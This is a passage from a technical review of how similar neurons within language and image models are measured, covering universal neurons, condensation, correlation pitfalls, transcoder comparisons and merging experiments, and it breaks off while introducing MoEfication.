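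They called a neuron "universal" if its excess correlation was above 0.5. Even a neuron whose correlation with its best match averages 0.7 does not qualify if random mixtures reach 0.4, because its excess is only 0.3.

In GPT2-medium, 1,253 neurons (about 1.3%) passed the cutoff. The share was similar in Pythia-160M but higher in GPT2-small, at 4.16%. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principle determines the cutoff, and the choice greatly affects how many neurons pass. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), Nandan, Chou and colleagues repeated the survey on GPT2-small at three points in training. At the last of these, 11.33% of neurons passed a cutoff of 0.4, 5.71% passed 0.5 and 2.41% passed 0.6. They used only 5 million tokens and compared the reference model with one other copy at a time, which may explain why their figure at 0.5 is higher than the original 4.16%. More than 80%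 of the neurons that passed at one checkpoint also passed at the next, so universality was fairly stable during training.

These percentages measure how often a neuron recurs across models, not how many duplicates it has within one model. Gurnee and colleagues found duplicates within a model when they inspected the universal neurons by hand. They found 105 neurons that are active on the start-of-sequence token, a special marker at the beginning of each text. The most common kind of universal neuron was one that is active on a particular word or word fragment, and each of these often had several near-duplicates too.

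For each neuron, Gurnee and colleagues looked for the neuron with the most similar input weights and the one with the most similar output weights. Very few neurons had a match close enough to be a copy. Universal neurons had much closer matches than other neurons did, so any duplication may be concentrated in that small group.

Some of the apparent duplicates also differed in their activations. The token "an" can be a whole word, the start of "anagram" or a piece of "Gigantism". Several neurons are active on such a token, but they don't always respond to its uses in the same way.

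Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, counted correlated neuron pairs within single layers of several larger models, including Phi-2 and Llama-2-7B, to see whether quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits, makes neurons more alike. Contrary to their expectation, the full-precision Phi-2 had more correlated pairs than the quantized versions. In Llama-2-7B, quantization made little difference.

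Pairs were classed as redundant if their correlation was above 0.8 in absolute value. This threshold is loose, since by the merging formula, replacing one neuron with a rescaled copy of the other at r = 0.8 loses 36% of the replaced neuron's variance. Pearson correlation also ignores scale. In Phi-2's first layer, about 21% of neurons stayed between −0.1 and 0.1 on the test data, and two such neurons can be highly correlated while contributing almost nothing.

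### Why would a model keep near-duplicates?

Two neurons that do the same job seem wasteful, since one neuron with output weights twice as large could replace them. Gurnee and colleagues offer five possible explanations for why models have such pairs.

Weight decay is one possible reason for near-duplicate neurons. Its penalty grows with the squared length of the weights, so splitting a neuron into several can lower the penalty. A neuron with input weights of length 1 and output weights of length 4 has a penalty of 1 + 16 = 17. Two copies with the same input weights and output weights of length 2 produce the same total output with a penalty of 2 × (1 + 4) = 10. But a single ReLU neuron can reduce the penalty to 4 + 4 = 8 by doubling its input weights and bias and halving its output weights, and splitting that neuron saves nothing. Weight decay therefore favours duplicates only if something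 prevents this rebalancing. GPT2's GELU activation might, because scaling the input to a GELU changes the shape of its response. Even then, the split with the lowest penalty is into exact copies, and the weights contain very few of those.

Dropout, which randomly zeroes parts of a network during training, does not make backup neurons useful in GPT2. Backups would help if dropout zeroed individual neurons, but GPT2 applies it only to the output of the whole MLP layer, as Gurnee and colleagues point out.

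Duplicates might also be remnants from an earlier stage of training, but this fits poorly with the large weights of universal neurons, since weight decay should shrink a neuron that no longer helps. In an experiment in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, zeroing 2,672 neurons in Pythia-160M that had matches in GPT2 made the model's predictions much worse than zeroing equally many unmatched neurons from the same layers. Some of the matched neurons could still be useless leftovers, because the experiment measured only the effect of zeroing the whole group.

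The two remaining explanations fit the weights better, because both predict weights that are similar but not identical. One is that near-duplicates respond to the same common feature but to different rare ones. The other is ensembling, in which several neurons estimate the same thing with partly independent errors, so their sum is more reliable than any one of them. If four neurons have independent errors of equal variance, the error of their average has a quarter of that variance.

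Ensembling has some further support. GPT2-medium has several late neurons that raise the scores of years and several that lower them. The neurons that lower them are active far more often when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues take this to mean that these neurons respond when a year is plausible but uncertain, and that the model combines many such estimates. Shilov and colleagues describe the contributions of the six neurons behind "an" in Llama-3.1-8B as unequal but partly substitutable, which would also fit this account.

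The lack of literal copies in the weight data is weak evidence against exact duplication, but it does not distinguish the other two explanations, rare features and ensembling. One way to distinguish them would be to collect the tokens on which two near-duplicates disagree most. The disagreements should look like noise if the neurons are ensembling, and should have something in common if the rare-feature explanation is right. The neurons for "an" are a small example of the rare-feature pattern, because some of them differ by the position of the token in a word.

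### Condensation

Research on training dynamics suggests that training can also produce near-duplicates that aren't useful. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) reviews evidence that neurons in the same layer tend to form groups with similar activations. The neurons in a group have input weights that point in nearly the same direction, or in opposite directions.

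All neurons in a layer follow the same update rule during training. If that rule pulls input weights towards only a few stable directions, and there are more neurons than directions, many neurons must end up sharing a direction. The number of groups usually grows as training continues and the network fits more detail. Small starting weights strengthen the effect. In a network trained on handwritten digits from very small weights, 32 image filters ended up in two groups with opposite directions. Dropout on neurons also strengthens it, because the remaining neurons at each step have to compensate for the dropped ones. Dropout can't have this effect in GPT2, for the reason given above, but the shared update rule applies to any layer of neurons.

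Condensation does not require similar output weights. Xu and colleagues describe how to split one neuron into two without changing the network's function. Both new neurons keep the original input weights, and their output vectors can be any two that add up to the original one. For instance, a neuron with output vector (2, 0) can become two neurons with output vectors (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their activation correlation is 1, but their output cosine is −0.8. A search for similar output weights would miss this pair, although merging the two neurons would not change the network's function.

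It is unclear how much condensation happens in large language models. Full condensation would leave many neurons in GPT2 with almost identical input weights, but Gurnee and colleagues found few. Xu and colleagues describe condensation as a tendency that training choices can strengthen or suppress, and warn against expecting the extreme form everywhere. In ResNet-18, an image classifier, condensation is clear in the last convolutional layer but not in the first. Mild condensation in GPT2 could produce near-duplicates without exact copies, but the weights would then look much like those expected under the rare-feature and ensembling accounts.

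### Matched neurons in larger models

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* extends the search for matched neurons beyond GPT2-medium, which is small by current standards, to models with up to about 30 billion parameters from the Pythia, GPT2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families. It counts two neurons in different models as a match if each is the other's most correlated neuron over about 10 million tokens, with no minimum correlation.

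The number of matches grows with the number of neurons raised to a power between roughly 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches, so the matched share falls by 60%. The clearest comparison is between pairs of Pythia models that differ only in size and random seed:

| Model | Neurons | Matched between two seeds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
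| Pythia-14M | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
| Pythia-31M | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
| Pythia-70M | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| Pythia-410M | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The same procedure found only 51 to 143 matches in untrained models of these sizes. In other model pairs, shuffling one model's inputs so that the activations no longer lined up left only about 20 to 100 matches. The matches therefore depend on what the models have learned.

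Pythia-410M has as many neurons as GPT2-medium, but four times as many matched neurons as Gurnee and colleagues counted in GPT2-medium. The different matching rules could easily explain this, since a mutual best match can still be weak. The mutual-best-match rule is also poorly suited to counting duplicates because it is one-to-one. If a model contains two nearly identical neurons, at most one of them can match a given neuron in another model, and the other may not be counted.

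In larger models, the output vectors of matched neurons also favour a small set of tokens more strongly, while those of other neurons show little such preference on average. The proposed explanation is that a model represents its most valuable features with dedicated neurons and mixes the rest. If the value of the r-th most valuable feature falls as r^(−β), with β above 1, the number of features with dedicated neurons grows as N^(1/β) in a model with N neurons. The measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2.

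The image model DINOv3 is one exception to the trend, perhaps because its training directly constrains its internal representations. Where the trend holds, most neurons in a large model are probably mixtures of features, so a typical comparison will be between two neurons that share only some of their features.

### What a high correlation can hide

Correlation is most misleading for such mixtures. Suppose neurons i and j are both active on feature F, which is present on 1% of tokens. Neuron i is also active on G and neuron j on H, each present on a separate 0.01% of tokens. If all activations are 0 or 1, the correlation between the two neurons is 0.99, even though they share only one of the two features each responds to.

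*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* includes a formula that explains why. If qᵢ is the ratio of shared to private variance in neuron i, and the private parts are uncorrelated, then

r = 1 / √((1 + 1/qᵢ)(1 + 1/qⱼ))

The derivation is for neurons in two different models, but the algebra is the same for two neurons in one model. Here F contributes a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, and each private feature contributes about 0.0001. The ratio of shared to private variance is 99 for both neurons, so r = 1/(1 + 1/99) = 0.99.

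Deleting neuron j and rescaling neuron i would lose only 2% of neuron j's variance, according to the merging formula. About half of that loss would fall on tokens with feature H, where the merged neuron would supply practically nothing. The other half would fall on tokens with feature G, where the merged neuron would add neuron j's output although neuron j would have been inactive. More data would not reveal the problem, because the correlation is still 0.99 in a corpus of 100 million tokens, 10,000 of which have H. Many ordinary words are about as rare as H, appearing about once in 10,000 tokens. If each neuron had ten private features, the correlation would be 0.91 even though only one of each neuron's eleven features would be shared.

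The correlation depends on the strength of the activations as well as their frequency. If both neurons activated ten times as strongly on their private features as on F, the private variance would be a hundred times larger and the correlation would fall to about 0.5. The correlation does not detect private features that are both rare and no stronger than the shared one.

Very strong activations on a few tokens cause the opposite problem. Two neurons might both have an activation of 50 on the start-of-sequence token and unrelated activations with a variance of 1 on all other tokens. In texts of 512 tokens, the start token is only 0.2% of the data, but it raises their correlation from 0 to 0.83. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this distortion by leaving start-of-sequence, padding and newline tokens out of their correlations. As a result, the correlations can't show how closely the 105 start-of-sequence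 neurons agree on the token that defines the group.

The choice of corpus can change which neurons match even when it hardly changes how many do. The scaling study matched neurons in two image models, first on real photographs and then on computer-generated images. The generated images produced about 93% as many matches, and the overlap between the two sets (shared matches divided by all matches found) was about 0.8. These figures imply that roughly one in seven of the matches from real photographs were missing with the generated images. For language models, the study compared token samples of different sizes from the same source. The set of matches became more stable as the sample grew, but only for that kind of text.

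### How much correlations can reveal

Despite these gaps, a search based on correlation alone can find neurons with very specific behaviour. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* takes one matched neuron in Pythia-6.9B that seemed to respond to JavaScript and uses its average activation to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection in six programming languages. The neuron scored 0.98 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. An unmatched neuron from the same layer, which also seemed to respond to JavaScript, scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 from random selection. The matching step that found the first neuron used no labels, though this is a single case.

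Many neurons in the brain's visual cortex respond most strongly to edges at a particular angle. Lässig (2026), in *Reading a neuron's tuning from its correlations with other neurons*, tested whether a computer model could recover these preferred angles from correlations. The model received only the correlations among 512 mouse neurons, without the film the mouse had watched or any labels for those neurons. Its average error was 25°, compared with 45° for an uninformed guess and 41° for the best fixed answer. When choosing only between horizontal and vertical, it was right for 79% of neurons, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer.

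Neurons with similar preferred angles respond similarly, so their correlations determine their order around a circle, but not which point on the circle is vertical. In the primary visual cortex, however, neurons that prefer one particular angle correlate more strongly with each other than neurons that prefer other angles do. Lässig argues that this irregularity fixes the circle's orientation, and the model recovered the orientation from simulated neurons with the same irregularity.

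The model did barely better than chance for diagonal angles. It needed training on other neurons from the same mouse whose preferences were known. In recordings from 33 other mice, it did not measurably beat the best fixed answer when each table covered only one animal.

The correlations in those recordings also depended heavily on the inputs. When the mice watched moving stripes, pairs of neurons with the same preferred angle had correlations about 0.05 higher than pairs with perpendicular preferences. The difference was only 0.005 when the mice watched natural films.

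The decoder also used each neuron's correlations with 511 others rather than a single r. Researchers could likewise compare two neurons in a language model by checking whether they have similar correlations with the rest of their layer. This would describe what activates them more fully than a single r does. Preferred angle also describes what activates a neuron, and Lässig's experiment did not examine how these neurons affect the cells they connect to.

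## Studies that compare output similarity with firing similarity

Nothing in the design of an MLP layer makes neurons with similar outputs active on the same inputs. Take two neurons with input weights vᵢ and vⱼ, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs, which records how the entries of x vary together over a dataset. Before the nonlinearity, the correlation between the neurons is

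vᵢᵀ Σ vⱼ / √(vᵢᵀ Σ vᵢ · vⱼᵀ Σ vⱼ)

The formula for the correlation between two neurons' activations doesn't include their output weights. Two neurons can also have a high correlation without similar input weights. If two entries of the input x correlate at 0.8, a neuron that takes input from only one of them and a neuron that takes input from only the other also correlate at 0.8, although their input weights are perpendicular. So if output similarity and firing similarity are related in a real network, the relationship comes from training, and only measurement can show how strong it is.

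### Grouping the units of digit classifiers

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared the two kinds of similarity in small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They expected different definitions of similarity to sort a layer's units into roughly the same groups. Their main experiment used 249 networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units and an output score for each of the ten digits. The networks differed in regularisation, the penalties or noise that restrain a network during training. The types used were weight decay, dropout and an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero.

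For every pair of units in a layer, Lange and colleagues calculated four measures on test images. Two of them are "upstream", because they depend on how inputs drive the units:

- *Activation covariance* is the numerator of the activation correlation.
- *Input sensitivity* starts from how much each unit's activation would change if each pixel changed slightly. It is the dot product of the two units' lists of changes.

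The other two are "downstream":

- *Output sensitivity* is the matching dot product at the other end. It uses how much each of the ten scores would change if the unit's activation changed slightly.
- *The loss Hessian* captures how far a small change in one unit's activation alters the other unit's effect on the loss, the error that training reduces.

All four measures are averages over images with the sign removed, so two units with opposite effects count as similar. Lange and colleagues also used a version of each measure scaled between 0 and 1. The scaled version of covariance is the absolute value of r.

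In the second hidden layer, scaled output sensitivity equals the absolute value of the output cosine. The ten scores are a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so a small change in unit i moves them along wᵢ on every image. In the first hidden layer the two measures can differ, because the change has to pass through ReLU units that may be off. Suppose units i and j write (1, 1) and (1, −1) to two units in the next layer. Their output cosine is 0. But if the second of those two units is inactive on every image, only the first coordinate affects the scores, and the scaled output sensitivity is 1. Output sensitivity is a cosine measured at the end of the network, after later layers have amplified some directions and blocked others.

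The loss Hessian is a close relative. With the usual cross-entropy loss and predicted probabilities p, its value in the last hidden layer is the average of

wᵢᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) wⱼ

which is another weighted dot product of the same output vectors. In an untrained network each digit gets a probability near 10%. Apart from a constant factor, the loss Hessian then differs from output sensitivity mainly in ignoring anything a unit adds equally to all ten scores. Some agreement between the downstream measures is therefore built in.

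To form groups, Lange and colleagues searched for the division of each layer with the highest modularity:

Q = Σₖ (eₖ − aₖ²)

Here eₖ is the share of the layer's total similarity that lies between members of group k, and aₖ is the share assigned to its members when each pair's similarity is split equally between the two units. For two groups of equal weight, about 25% of the similarity would fall inside each by chance, which gives a Q of 0. If each group holds 45%, Q is 2 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.4. The search determines the number of groups, which was rarely more than six for 64 units.

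Lange and colleagues then compared the groups from different measures, using a score between 0 (unrelated) and 1 (one grouping predicts the other). Groups usually agreed well when both measures were upstream or both were downstream, and agreed little when one was upstream and the other downstream. The pattern is clear, but the paper shows the scores only as heat maps and describes them in words, so the exact size of the difference isn't given. The same split appeared in networks with 256 units per layer and in networks with five hidden layers.

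A layer might have several almost equally good groupings, so two measures could pick different ones by chance. Lange and colleagues checked for this by calculating the modularity of the groups found with one measure under another, and found broadly the same pattern.

The downstream measures already agreed with one another in untrained networks, as expected from the algebra, so their agreement is little evidence of what a network has learned. The upstream measures came to agree with one another only through training, and Lange and colleagues found little agreement even between them when regularisation was weak. Training also slightly increased the agreement between upstream and downstream measures, but it was moderate only under a strong L1 penalty, and then only for the unscaled downstream measures. Unscaled measures also reflect the size of a unit's effect, so this agreement may come partly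 from separating strong units from weak ones.

Dropout had the largest effect on modularity, especially for the upstream measures. It hardly changed the number of groups, and Lange and colleagues conclude that it turns the units within a group into near-copies of each other. If those units matched in their output weights as well as their activations, strong dropout should have made the two families of measures agree more closely, but Lange and colleagues point out such agreement only with L1. Dropout's near-copies therefore seem to be alike mainly in their activations. By the merging formula, that would be enough to merge them with little harm to the network, but Lange and colleagues did not test this by removing or merging units.

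Comparing groups is also an imprecise way to compare measures, because two measures could be correlated across the 2,016 pairs in a layer of 64 units and still produce different best groupings. Recognising digits may not require distinct groups of units. Lange and colleagues think the two families could align better in larger models with more structured tasks.

### The two sides of a gated neuron

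Shabalin and Piotrowski compare the neurons of a much larger model, Gemma 3 4B, with the units of a transcoder. The model's neurons are gated, so a comparison has to account for their signs first.

A gated neuron's activation is a = σ(g)u, where g is the dot product of x with the gate's input vector, u is the dot product with the other input vector, and σ is the nonlinearity. Strong activations mostly occur when g is large and positive. In that range σ(g) is close to g, so the activation is approximately

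gu = ¼ [(g + u)² − (g − u)²]

The activation is strongly positive when x points along the sum of the gate vector and the other input vector, and strongly negative when x points along the gate vector minus the other input vector. With g = 3, for example, the activation is about 9 if u = 3 and about −9 if u = −3. Shabalin and Piotrowski found strong positive and strong negative activations about equally often. The two directions are roughly perpendicular if the two input vectors have similar lengths, so largely different inputs trigger the positive and negative activations.

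Treating a neuron's positive and negative activations as one unit can distort both output similarity and activation correlation. Suppose neuron i has the output vector (1, 0) and activates positively after "New", while neuron j has the output vector (−1, 0) and activates negatively after "Duke of". Both move the residual stream along (1, 0), which promotes "York". The neurons are complementary, but their output cosine of −1 makes them look opposed.

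The activation correlation can also understate a match when a neuron takes both positive and negative values. Suppose a neuron has an activation of +1 on 1% of tokens, −1 on another 1% and 0 elsewhere. Its correlation with a unit that is active on exactly the first 1% is only 0.71, even though its positive side matches that unit perfectly.

Splitting each neuron into a positive and a negative unit, with output vectors w and −w, removes both problems. The split can reflect a real distinction. In layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, one neuron's activation depends on how far along a line of text a token is, and the transcoder has a separate unit for each side. The encoder and decoder cosines average 0.82 for one match and 0.81 for the other.

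### Same output, different trigger

Shabalin and Piotrowski ran the most direct test of whether output similarity predicts firing. They paired transcoder units with neurons from the same layer, drawing 43 pairs from each of seven layers, for a total of 301. In every pair, the unit's decoder had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the neuron's output vector. They let the similarity between the unit's encoder and the neuron's input direction vary from 0.3 to 1. Over 20,320 tokens, 238 of the units were active more than 50 times, often enough to analyse.

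They then measured how well the neuron's activation predicted whether the transcoder unit was active, using the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that the neuron's activation is higher on a random token where the unit is active than on a random token where it is inactive. A value of 1 means that the activation is higher on every active token than on every inactive one, and 0.5 is chance level. Because a unit might match either high or low activations of a neuron, Shabalin and Piotrowski count an AUC of 0.1 as 0.9, which makes 0.5 the lowest possible result.

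The median AUC was 0.977, but 29% of the pairs scored below 0.7. Few pairs were in between: most had an AUC either above 0.95 or below 0.85. The similarity of the encoders accounts for much of the difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski give medians for 198 of the pairs on a rescaled version of the AUC, which convert to these values:

| Encoder cosine | Pairs | Median AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.50 | 29 | 0.61 |
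| 0.50 to 0.70 | 15 | 0.66 |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 35 | 0.98 |
| 0.85 to 1.00 | 119 | 0.998 |

All of these pairs passed the same strict test on their outputs. When the encoders were dissimilar, the neuron predicted the unit's activity only slightly better than chance. The overall median is high partly because 119 of the 198 pairs are in the top band, and it would be lower if each band had the same number of pairs. The median also rose with depth, from 0.56 in layer 10 to 0.87 in layer 15 and at least 0.98 in the four layers tested from layer 20 onwards.

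Two units can have a very high AUC without being active equally often. In layer 22, a transcoder unit that matched a neuron at both ends typically fired about a third as often as the neuron, where a neuron counts as firing when it is among the 32 strongest in its layer. Suppose a neuron is active on 3% of tokens and a unit on 1%, all of them within the neuron's 3%, and every activation is 0 or 1. The AUC is 0.99, because the neuron is inactive on nearly all of the tokens where the unit is inactive. The correlation is only 0.57, because the unit contributes nothing on two thirds of the tokens where the neuron writes its vector.

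These results may not carry over directly to two neurons in the same model. A transcoder is trained to imitate the layer, so when a unit copies a neuron's output, training also favours firing when that neuron fires. Training does not push two neurons to match in this way, so pairs of neurons with similar outputs may well differ in their firing more often than these unit-neuron pairs did. However, some of the mismatches may be artefacts of the transcoder. In transcoders of another type, Shabalin and Piotrowski found many units whose encoders had stayed close to their random starting directions.

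Neurons can also fire similarly without sharing a feature. To study how the model keeps track of line length, Shabalin and Piotrowski wrapped passages of *Pride and Prejudice* into lines of fixed width and averaged each unit's activity at each character position. The profiles of 462 neurons correlated above 0.7 with that of one transcoder unit, but none of these neurons had input weights aligned with the unit's encoder. The unit had a broad, smooth profile, which many neurons can match without responding to the same thing. Averaging by position also hides every other difference between the tokens.

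### Features from the same documents

Two units can have related output vectors without being active on the same token. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) tested whether SAE units that are active in the same stretches of text also have similar decoder vectors. They used an SAE with about 16,000 units, trained on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and ran the model on 50,000 documents. They counted two units as co-occurring if both were active somewhere in the same block of 256 tokens.

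Li and colleagues grouped the units twice, once by co-occurrence and once by the cosine between their decoder vectors. Of the five co-occurrence scores they tried, the phi coefficient, which is the Pearson correlation of two yes-or-no records, produced groups that most closely matched the cosine-based ones. When the units were divided into two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. When they were divided into three, the English group split roughly into one for dialogue and short messages and one for scientific papers.

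They compared the cosine-based groups with the co-occurrence groups using a score that corrects for chance agreement, then shuffled the labels of the cosine-based groups to get a baseline. The real agreement was 954 standard deviations above that baseline. They also trained a simple classifier to predict a unit's co-occurrence group from its decoder vector. On units held out from training, its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the accuracy with random vectors.

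These figures rule out chance but don't show how strong the relationship is. With 16,000 units, shuffled labels give nearly the same score every time, so even modest agreement is many standard deviations from the shuffled average. Comparing single pairs is more informative. Units had higher phi coefficients with their nearest neighbours by decoder cosine than with randomly chosen units, and the difference was clear at layer 12 but less clear at layer 0.

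Co-occurrence within a block of 256 tokens is also a loose standard for firing together. A unit for "theorem" and a unit for "equals" could co-occur in every mathematics paper without ever being active on the same token. Such a pair would have no effective interference, however much their decoders overlapped. The result supports a link between a unit's output direction and its topic, which is a much weaker claim than a link between output direction and what activates the unit on a given token.

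Li and colleagues leave open why the link exists. The December and Christmas example offers one explanation, since a network with too few dimensions for its features can benefit from giving related features similar vectors. A smaller experiment by Prieto and colleagues shows how much this depends on the number of dimensions. They trained ReLU autoencoders on 12 features arranged in a ring, with neighbours tending to be active together, and kept these correlations the same while varying the size of the compressed vector. Features that were often active together had similar directions only when the compressed vector had fewer than six dimensions, in which case the features' vectors formed the same ring. With six to ten dimensions, the network arranged the vectors in opposite pairs. With twelve, the features' directions were all perpendicular to one another.

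### Similar meaning, different job

Many researchers judge firing similarity by looking at what two neurons respond to most strongly. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) automate this for image models in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. For each neuron, they collect the image crops that activate it most (about 30 in the ImageNet experiments), use a separate model to turn each crop into a vector that represents its content, and average the vectors. They measure how similar two neurons' meanings are by the cosine between their averages, and use this to score redundancy.

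They warn that neurons that are redundant in meaning might not be redundant in function. Zebra stripes and striped boarfish stripes look alike, so two neurons that respond to them would get similar averages, but a classifier that has to tell the two animals apart needs both neurons. This is an example rather than an experiment, but their search results illustrate the danger. When they searched an image classifier for neurons related to "person", the two closest matches were a neuron that responded to hijabs and one that responded to dark skin, and neither could replace the other.

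The score uses only the strongest activations and ignores the output weights, so it can miss differences in what two neurons write and in when they are weakly active.

### Reading a disagreement

Within one layer, similar input weights make similar firing almost certain. If two ungated neurons have the same input direction, each applies the same nonlinear function to a scaled and shifted copy of the same number. They will be active on mostly the same tokens in any dataset unless their biases are very different. For gated neurons, both input vectors must match. Comparing input weights takes no more compute than comparing output weights, and in the transcoder test it separated the pairs that fired together from those that didn't.

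A high correlation between neurons with dissimilar input weights is less reliable because it comes from Σ, the covariance of the inputs, and can disappear when the corpus changes. For example, the two neurons that each read one entry of x would stop correlating in any text where those entries varied independently.

Two neurons with similar output vectors but a low activation correlation may be complementary, as when one raises "York" after "New" and the other raises it after "Duke of". Or one may cover a special case of the other. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs of different sizes on vectors representing scientific abstracts. They matched each unit in a larger SAE with the unit in a smaller one whose decoder vector had the highest cosine similarity to its own. A broad unit in the smaller SAE often splits into several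 units for narrower topics in the larger one. These write in similar directions to the broad unit but are active on only some of its inputs.

In the opposite case, where the correlation is high but the output cosine is low, the two neurons usually make different contributions on the same inputs. They could still have the same effect if later layers block the directions in which they differ, as with the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) in the digit classifier. A researcher can check for this by measuring output sensitivity, which requires running the model and calculating gradients.

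None of these studies plotted output cosine against activation correlation for pairs of neurons in a language model. A researcher could calculate both measures, along with the input cosines, for all of the about 8.4 million pairs in a layer of GPT2-medium without much difficulty.

When two neurons have similar outputs but a modest or low correlation, the overlap in their active tokens shows whether they are complementary or one covers a special case of the other. Suppose again that one neuron is active on 3% of tokens and another on 1%. If the second covers a special case of the first, the correlation is 0.57, as in the transcoder example. If they are complementary and never active together, the correlation is −0.02. Deleting the narrower neuron would only weaken the output in the first case, because the broader neuron still supplies it on the same tokens, but would remove it from those tokens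 entirely in the second.

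## Merging and pruning experiments as a test of redundancy

If a measure picks out neurons that do the same job, merging them should harm a network less than merging the same number of neurons chosen at random. Compression research includes many experiments of this kind, because engineers want smaller networks. Unlike the surveys, these experiments change the network and measure how it behaves afterwards. But the results also depend on what else the engineers adjust and which alternative they compare the merge with.

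### From several neurons to one

Most merging methods take the same steps within a layer.

1. Describe each neuron by a list of numbers, such as its weights or its activations on a sample of inputs.
2. Sort the lists into groups. The usual method is k-means, which looks for k groups whose members lie as close as possible to their group's average.
3. Give each group one representative, either an existing member or a new neuron with averaged input weights.
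4. Add up the members' output vectors and give the sum to the representative.

Step 4 is exact when the members always have the same activation, but in practice activations differ. Suppose the representative of neurons i and j manages to produce the average of their two activations. It then writes ½(aᵢ + aⱼ)(wᵢ + wⱼ), which differs from what the pair wrote by

½(aᵢ − aⱼ)(wᵢ − wⱼ)

The error is zero if either the activations or the output vectors match. Output similarity can therefore reduce the error from this kind of merge, although it does not appear in the earlier merging formula, where the surviving neuron kept its own activation. But a single neuron has to produce the average activation, and it generally cannot do so for neurons that activate on different inputs, such as those for "New" and "Duke of", as explained earlier.

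### Correlated units in BERT and XLNet

In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) used activation correlation to look for redundancy in two early language models, BERT and XLNet. Their "neurons" are entries of the model's running state rather than MLP neurons, with 768 at each of 13 points in the network, or 9,984 in all. They recorded these units over about 44,000 tokens and defined the distance between two units as 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between their activations. They then grouped the units using a distance cutoff and kept one random unit from each group.

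They trained new classifiers on the units they kept, rather than putting the reduced set back into the model. The classifiers covered eleven tasks, such as tagging parts of speech and judging sentiment. With a distance threshold of 0.7, they could discard 85% of BERT's units and 92% of XLNet's without lowering average accuracy.

A distance of 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of 0.3. By the merging formula, replacing one unit with a rescaled copy of another at r = 0.3 loses 91% of the original unit's variance, so many of the discarded units probably had no close substitute among those that remained. The classifiers did not need close substitutes because they could learn new ways to combine the roughly 1,500 remaining units.

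Another of their results suggests that the tasks were easy. On at least one word-level task, 11 of BERT's 13 layers each reached 99% of the accuracy of all the layers together. Dalvi and colleagues could have kept any one of those layers, discarded the other 92% of the units without calculating correlations, and lost about 1% of the accuracy. They compared the clustered set with the full set, but to show that the correlations helped, the clustered set would have to beat a random set of the same size.

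At a stricter threshold of 0.3, about 95% of the groups stayed within one layer or two adjacent ones. The architecture alone would produce some of this pattern, since each layer adds to the running state and leaves much of it unchanged.

### Weights against activations in sigmoid networks

Kuniya and Ohkubo (2026), in *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks*, compared two ways of choosing which neurons to merge. They trained ten networks, each with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer, to recognise handwritten digits. The neurons used the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. One method represented each neuron by its input weights, bias and output weights, and the other by its activations on 10,000 training images. Both methods grouped the neurons with k-means, and Kuniya and Ohkubo did not retrain the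 networks after merging.

They also compared two ways of building the representative. The simpler one averages the weights of the group's members, giving more influence to members with larger weights. The other, inverse-activation regression, works backwards from the activation the representative should have. If two neurons with equally long output vectors have activations of 0.9 and 0.7 on some image, the target is 0.8. The sigmoid produces 0.8 from an input of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, so the representative's weighted sum on that image should be 1.39. Doing this for every image gives a set of linear equations, and least squares finds the input weights and bias that come closest to satisfying them. They then added the output vectors, as in step 4.

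Grouping by weights and rebuilding by regression gave the highest average accuracy on the digits. When few neurons remained, grouping by weights was more accurate than grouping by activations at the same network size. The same pattern appeared on images of clothing, with smaller differences. The paper plots the accuracies but doesn't give exact values.

Kuniya and Ohkubo conclude that it is better to use weights to decide which neurons to group and activations to determine what should replace them. They argue that activations on a sample of images carry only part of the information about a neuron. Consistent with this, feeding the networks random noise instead of images made activation-based grouping much worse, although the noise was still useful for fitting the replacements.

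However, the comparison does not isolate weights from activations. The weight lists included each neuron's input and output weights, while the activations described only when it was active. Kuniya and Ohkubo remark that output weights helped detect similar neurons in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures. The error formula above suggests why. In the regression method, each member's share in the target activation is proportional to the length of its output vector. With those shares, the error for a pair is proportional to √(1 − c), where c is the cosine between their output vectors. If the two vectors point the same way, this step adds no error, even if one is ten times as long, and the only error left comes from fitting the representative.

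The regression needs a nonlinearity that can be reversed, and Kuniya and Ohkubo tested only the sigmoid. ReLU cannot be reversed because it maps every negative input to zero. GPT2's GELU cannot be reversed either, because it dips slightly below zero and comes back up, so some pairs of inputs have the same output. The grouping step would work in a language model, but its ranking of weights above activations may not carry over from small digit classifiers.

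### Groups of neurons that run together

*MoEfication* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) offers another way to compare the two kinds of grouping in language models, without removing or merging neurons. It divides the MLP layers of trained models into groups of 32 neurons, called experts, and runs only some of the experts for each input. It aims to put neurons that are active together into the same expert, so that a few experts cover most of the activity.

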